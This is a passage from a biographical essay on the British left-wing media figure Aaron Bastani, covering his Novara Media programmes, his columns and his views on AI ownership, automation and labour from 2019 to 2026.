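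The subjects are often unexpected for a left-wing channel. A 2024 episode was about whether humanity was heading for "population collapse", a worry more common on the right. In its introduction to the episode, Novara Media contrasts the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s with the newer fear of decline, and attributes falling birth rates to city life, greater equality between the sexes and access to birth control. The subject is awkward for people on the left partly because they welcome at least the last two of these causes.

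Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay level, and in England and Wales the figure was about 1.4 in 2024. At that rate, 100 people have about 67 children and 44 grandchildren. Meanwhile, the grandparents live longer and need more care. Bastani had already named ageing as one of the five crises in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, where he expected technology to relieve it. The Downstream episode covered the same problem but focused on births.

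Another episode, "How the British Establishment Really Works", was about the closeness of British journalists to the politicians they cover, an older interest of Novara's. Bastani's guests around that time included Carla Denyer, then co-leader of the Green Party, who had become an MP in July 2024. They discussed media bias, Nigel Farage and the odder traditions of Westminster. A later episode was about whether we are living through the end of an empire.

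### Columns and other people's programmes

Since leaving Labour, Bastani has often written about its rivals on the left. For Novara, he wrote a feature on how the Greens were winning support and an opinion piece saying he would have voted for George Galloway, the former Labour MP who founded the Workers Party, until Galloway said that gay people weren't "normal". He also writes regularly about Israel, including its 2025 war with Iran, and has accused Starmer's Labour of having room only for Israel's most aggressive supporters.

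He also writes about media ownership and local government. When the Guardian's owners agreed to sell the Observer, its Sunday sister paper, he argued that they were practically giving it away. "Southern England Needs Metro Mayors" argued that the south should have elected regional mayors like Greater Manchester's. In 2025 the government listed Hampshire and Sussex among the areas that would get one. The idea requires no new technology and fits with the local purchasing and regional banks he proposed in 2019.

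In *The Dignity of Labour* (2021), the Labour MP Jon Cruddas grouped Bastani with writers who, he said, cared more about educated, cosmopolitan young people than about workers. Andrew Fisher, formerly Corbyn's head of policy, thought Cruddas had misread Bastani's views on technology. Bastani's recent work has dealt more directly with the places Cruddas had in mind. Novara Media lists under his name an interview with Mothin Ali, the Greens' deputy leader, who argues that the left stopped listening to post-industrial towns and so left them open to Farage. On a podcast recorded in August 2025, Bastani discussed immigration, identity politics and why Labour was failing to win people over. He has also said that he realised in his late thirties how far Catholicism had shaped his political values.

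Bastani has argued his case to audiences inclined to disagree with him. He has written for the New Statesman and for UnHerd, an opinion site that publishes many critics of the liberal left. He has also been a guest on TRIGGERnometry, an interview show run by the comedians Konstantin Kisin and Francis Foster, whose audience leans well to his right.

In May 2024 Bastani sided with GB News, a right-wing television channel, against the broadcasting regulator. Ofcom had ruled that an hour-long programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from an audience broke the rules on impartiality. Chapman (2024), in *'Rishi Sunak was torn to shreds!'*, reported Bastani's view that the ruling was "absurd", given how badly the audience had treated Sunak. Bastani was judging the questions, but Ofcom objected mainly that neither the audience nor the presenter did much to challenge Sunak's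 answers about his government's record with an election approaching. Still, Bastani's position is consistent with his career. Novara is openly partisan, and Ofcom's impartiality rules for television do not apply to it because it publishes online.

In August 2026 Bastani apologised for his comments on X about Jason Arday, a former University of Cambridge professor who had since died. "Professionally I erred," he said in a video that Novara posted on 18 August, "but ethically I really screwed up." He described the comments as "bile" and the opposite of journalism, which he called "a quest for the truth". The Spectator Australia (2026) quoted the video in a hostile commentary.

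## Statements and interviews on artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Bastani has talked about artificial intelligence mostly as an interviewer, so his own views are easy to confuse with those of his guests or with Novara's headlines. He gave an early statement of his own in June 2019, when Novara interviewed him about his new book and a viewer asked whether artificial intelligence would replace government. Xenogothic's blog post *AGI* transcribes his answer. Borrowing a point from the journalist Paul Mason, Bastani said that people had deferred to "The Market" for 35 years, and that replying to a policy proposal with "the market won't allow it" ended the discussion. "How is that any different to a machine?" he asked. He said that obeying a fixed set of rules took "agency away from human beings", so in the most market-minded countries machine control had in a sense already arrived.

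In Bastani's view, a government that gives in to the bond market is much like a cabinet that has agreed to do whatever a computer program recommends. For example, when a government wants to borrow money to build council houses, investors may sell its bonds, interest rates rise and the finance minister drops the plan, although nobody in particular decided against the houses. The comparison is useful because it applies even to a crude program, which could still govern people who had promised never to overrule it.

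The comparison between bond markets and AI fails in other ways. Bond prices result from the choices of many people, who can change their minds, and nobody designed them to pursue a goal. A company chooses what to train an AI system for and can retrain it, so someone can be held responsible. Politicians also blame the market for stopping them from doing things they never wanted to do, which is a human excuse rather than machine control. Bastani never really answered the viewer, who may have wanted to know whether software would one day draft laws or decide benefit claims. He also left open the blogger's question of whether someone who wants to automate work should want to "unautomate" government.

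### Karen Hao and the ownership of OpenAI

His fullest discussion of AI came six years later, on Downstream, with the American journalist Karen Hao. She had trained as an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had just published *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, based on some 300 interviews. Novara Media released the conversation as a video, *Silicon Valley Insider Exposes Cult-Like AI Companies* (2025), and two days later as a podcast, *Exposing The True Costs of AI w/ Karen Hao* (2025). Neither title is a quotation from Bastani. Coconote's *AI Industry and Society Impact* is a rough transcript without speaker labels, though the questions usually make it clear who is talking.

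Hao mainly argues that the big AI companies have become empires that take other people's data, land, water and cheap labour. She thinks they will erode democracy if nobody restrains them. Bastani asked whether they resembled the East India Company, and she said she increasingly used that comparison herself. The East India Company began as a small trading firm, gained economic and then political power in India, and had the British state behind it throughout. Hao thought Donald Trump's administration might be letting American AI firms expand abroad because it hoped to treat what they built as national assets.

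Bastani then offered what he called a "retort". He said he was a socialist and added, "I kind of like the idea of SpaceX being nationalized". He also liked the idea of the federal government holding 51 per cent of OpenAI, Tesla and Meta. Hao replied that she objected less to nationalisation than to the administration's reasons for it, and to its leaving the companies unregulated in the meantime.

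This is his clearest statement on who should own AI, though he put it as a challenge to a guest and didn't develop it. A 51 per cent stake would let a government outvote the other shareholders, but they would still expect profits, so it falls well short of the common ownership in his book. It also fits badly with what he said about Britain later in the interview. He called the country's dependence on American technology firms "a colonial exploitative relationship" and complained that a fraction of every card payment goes to the United States. If the US government owned most of OpenAI, Britain would be just as dependent and would also have to deal with a foreign government. Alex Williams, whose *Inventing the Future* had made a similar case for full automation, has suggested a possible solution. He told AlgorithmWatch, for *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, that automation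 on the left's terms would need AI under popular control, through the state or "a supranational institution".

Bastani was less settled on what the technology is worth. He compared the investment boom to the Dutch tulip mania and said nobody had yet found a plausible commercial model for AI. Yet a few minutes earlier he had argued that the spending only made sense if the winner gained a monopoly on "the most transformational technology since the steam engine". Both could be true, since investors lost fortunes on railways that turned out to be useful. But the tulip comparison has aged badly, because AI companies' revenue was growing five to ten times a year by early 2026, and tulips never had that kind of revenue growth.

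He moved towards critics of his book on two points. One was Britain's falling energy use. He told Hao that this had been a good story and "I kind of bought it", but that "we stopped making things" and East Asia now makes them instead, as his reviewers had pointed out. Hao cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres would within five years add between half and 1.2 times Britain's annual energy consumption to the world's demand. Bastani said data centres produced 3 to 3.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, which is several times too high, since they used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024.

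The other point was the badly paid work behind automation, which Mueller had raised in 2019. Hao had interviewed Kenyan workers who earned a few dollars an hour sorting descriptions of violence and child abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. She had also met a Venezuelan refugee in Colombia who set an alarm to wake her at night whenever a labelling task appeared, because other workers would take it within seconds. Bastani contrasted their pay with Elon Musk's fortune and said that the value came from their work. This standard Marxist view is awkward for a writer who expects machines to replace labour altogether.

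He also admitted to being surprised by how much personality mattered. Speaking about Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he said that as a Marxist he looked for large structural causes, "and then you sort of realize actually this guy's really charismatic". The remark bears on Featherstone's complaint that technology drives history in Bastani's book. Hao's account of OpenAI describes many decisions that could have gone differently. The company pursued ever larger models while other researchers were trying to make small ones work, and it kept using an expensive method for generating images after a European academic had shown that a few hundred chips were enough.

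Bastani asked Hao whether the industry would end democracy, and she said it would on its present course. He gave no direct view on whether AI could cause human extinction, on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on particular regulations, though he warned against repeating the hands-off approach governments had taken to social media.

### Zoltan Istvan and William MacAskill

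That autumn Bastani debated Zoltan Istvan, an American who was running for governor of California, at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival in London. They agreed that machines would do nearly all work but disagreed about whether that was a reason to dismantle capitalism. In the fullest account of the debate, *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI*, Istvan (2025) writes that capitalism is still needed to pay for the inventions that will bring abundance, after which it will probably dissolve into something more collective. He says Bastani sees the same endpoint but "wants to leap straight to it".

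"Leap" is unfair to the book, which begins with local purchasing rules and regional banks, but the two men do disagree about timing. Istvan's best argument is that investors pay for research because they expect to profit from it, and a government that announced the end of profit might never get the machines. But waiting would weaken workers, who can win concessions now because employers need them. A strike by people whose jobs a machine already does would achieve very little. Istvan expects capitalism to give way peacefully, and somebody has to explain why the owners would give up control just when they no longer needed anyone else. Featherstone put much the same question to Bastani in 2019, and Bastani at least has a programme for governments to carry out before that point.

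William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also worries about who would hold power in such an economy. His Downstream episode with Bastani came out on 13 October 2025. According to Novara Media's *Democracy Is Under Massive Threat From AI w/ William MacAskill* (2025), they discussed what AI might invent, how it could redistribute power and whether democracy could cope. The episode description refers to "a machine capable of augmenting its own intelligence", which is how Bastani had described artificial general intelligence (AGI) to Hao, when he thought such a machine more plausible than a sentient one. The headline about democracy is Novara's, and the description doesn't make clear whether Bastani shared MacAskill's fears.

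MacAskill set out those fears in another interview, on Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer. He thought it more likely than not that AI would bring enormous change, possibly within five or ten years, and that AI scientists would eventually replace human ones completely. He said people might lose control to systems with "quite alien preferences", but he worried most about "intense concentration of power". That risk applies to public ownership as well as private, because a state that owned the machines would depend less on its citizens' work and taxes, so they would have less influence over it. The co-operatives and local banks Bastani prefers would spread power more widely than a federal stake in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how a town could own a frontier AI company.

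### The 2026 dispute over the left and AI

In February 2026, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans named Bastani as an exception to what he saw as the left's neglect of AI. Kagan-Kans accused left-wing intellectuals of dismissing chatbots as autocomplete because they work by predicting the next word. He replied that a system may have to build some representation of the world to predict well across so much text, and that developers now also train models to work through problems step by step. As evidence that Bastani was an exception, he cited the 2019 book and a 2015 remark in which Bastani called for a working week of 10 or 12 hours and a guaranteed social wage. Both predate ChatGPT by years, so they show Bastani's early interest in automation but not his views on current systems.

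In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson replied that leftists judge a technology by whether it improves people's lives and livelihoods, and that AI had so far mainly benefited those who sell it. She found it funny that Kagan-Kans had cited Bastani, who "does not appear to be on board with generative AI", but she didn't quote him. The Hao interview partly supports her. When Hao compared careless uses of AI to taking a rocket from Dublin to London, Bastani suggested that using free tools to make "stupid images of nonsense" was an example. He also said OpenAI was doing "terrible things". But he wouldn't want the state to take a majority stake in something he considered worthless, so he seems to object to the owners and the more wasteful uses.

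Others on the left disagreed about the charge. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* disputed it, while Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, accepted that the left risked losing the argument and said it needed to "get our story straight".

Bastani interviewed Hao again in June 2026, when billions of people were using AI. He had begun their first interview, a year earlier, by asking her what AI was. The questions listed in Novara Media's *AI Billionaires Want to Control Every Aspect of Your Life* were mostly about money and power. They covered changes at the top of the AI companies, the sources of Musk's wealth, the effect of AI on the economy and the forms that resistance was taking.

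Michael Walker presented Novara Media's *Cory Doctorow on the Big AI Lie* (2026) that September while Bastani was on leave, so the episode shows the range of views on Novara rather than Bastani's own opinion. Its introduction lists the claims that AI will take everyone's jobs and might kill us all, and says that "on Novara, we take seriously" such claims. Doctorow, a writer, thinks taking them seriously is a mistake, because talk of machines replacing workers helps technology executives sell overpriced shares. If he is right that machines won't replace workers, Bastani's book loses its main premise.

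### Full automation in late 2026

The book's forecast that robots and AI would take over most labour looks less fanciful than it did in 2019, but is still a long way from coming true. Mercedes-Benz has tested humanoid robots in its factories, but a robot has to be very reliable before it can replace a worker. A robot that handled a thousand parts a day and got 99 per cent of them right would still make ten mistakes a day, and someone would have to be there to fix them.

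Chatbots have spread through offices much faster than humanoid robots have through factories. But a program that could do every desk job still couldn't do the work of builders, cleaners and carers, which Bastani also expects to shrink.

AI also fits his economics less neatly than a digital song does, because a chatbot needs chips and electricity to compute every new answer. The marginal cost is small but not zero, and training the model can be very expensive. Bastani recognised the expense of training when he told Hao that a non-profit could never have matched Google's spending on computing power. Costs can still fall fast. When Bastani asked Hao about DeepSeek, a Chinese model, she said it had matched leading American models with far less computing. That helps his case for abundance, though cheaper models don't by themselves change who owns the best ones.

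Liu (2025) argues in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, published in the journal tripleC, that capitalism is unlikely to produce "fully automated luxury communism", by which he means a future without work in which the gains are widely shared. He reasons from Marx that workers who lose their jobs to machines have to compete for the remaining jobs, so wages fall and employers have less reason to automate. For example, a robot that costs £20,000 a year to own and run would save money if it replaced a worker on £30,000, but not if desperate people would do the job for £15,000. His evidence is mixed. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by 45 per cent in the year or so after ChatGPT appeared, yet the American labour force grew by four million between late 2022 and September 2024. The labour force includes people looking for work, so its growth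 doesn't show that there were enough jobs.

Bastani would accept Liu's conclusion, since he too thinks private owners will keep the gains, and Liu presents Marx as seeing a desirable future of work only under communism. But Liu's reasoning undercuts the book's account of how capitalism ends. That account depends on machines causing mass unemployment, whereas Liu argues that low wages slow the adoption of machines and capitalism continues with a large, badly paid workforce. Liu's argument works better for robots than for software. If a program can draft a contract for a few pence, no lawyer can live on a wage low enough to compete, so cheap labour will not protect that job for long.
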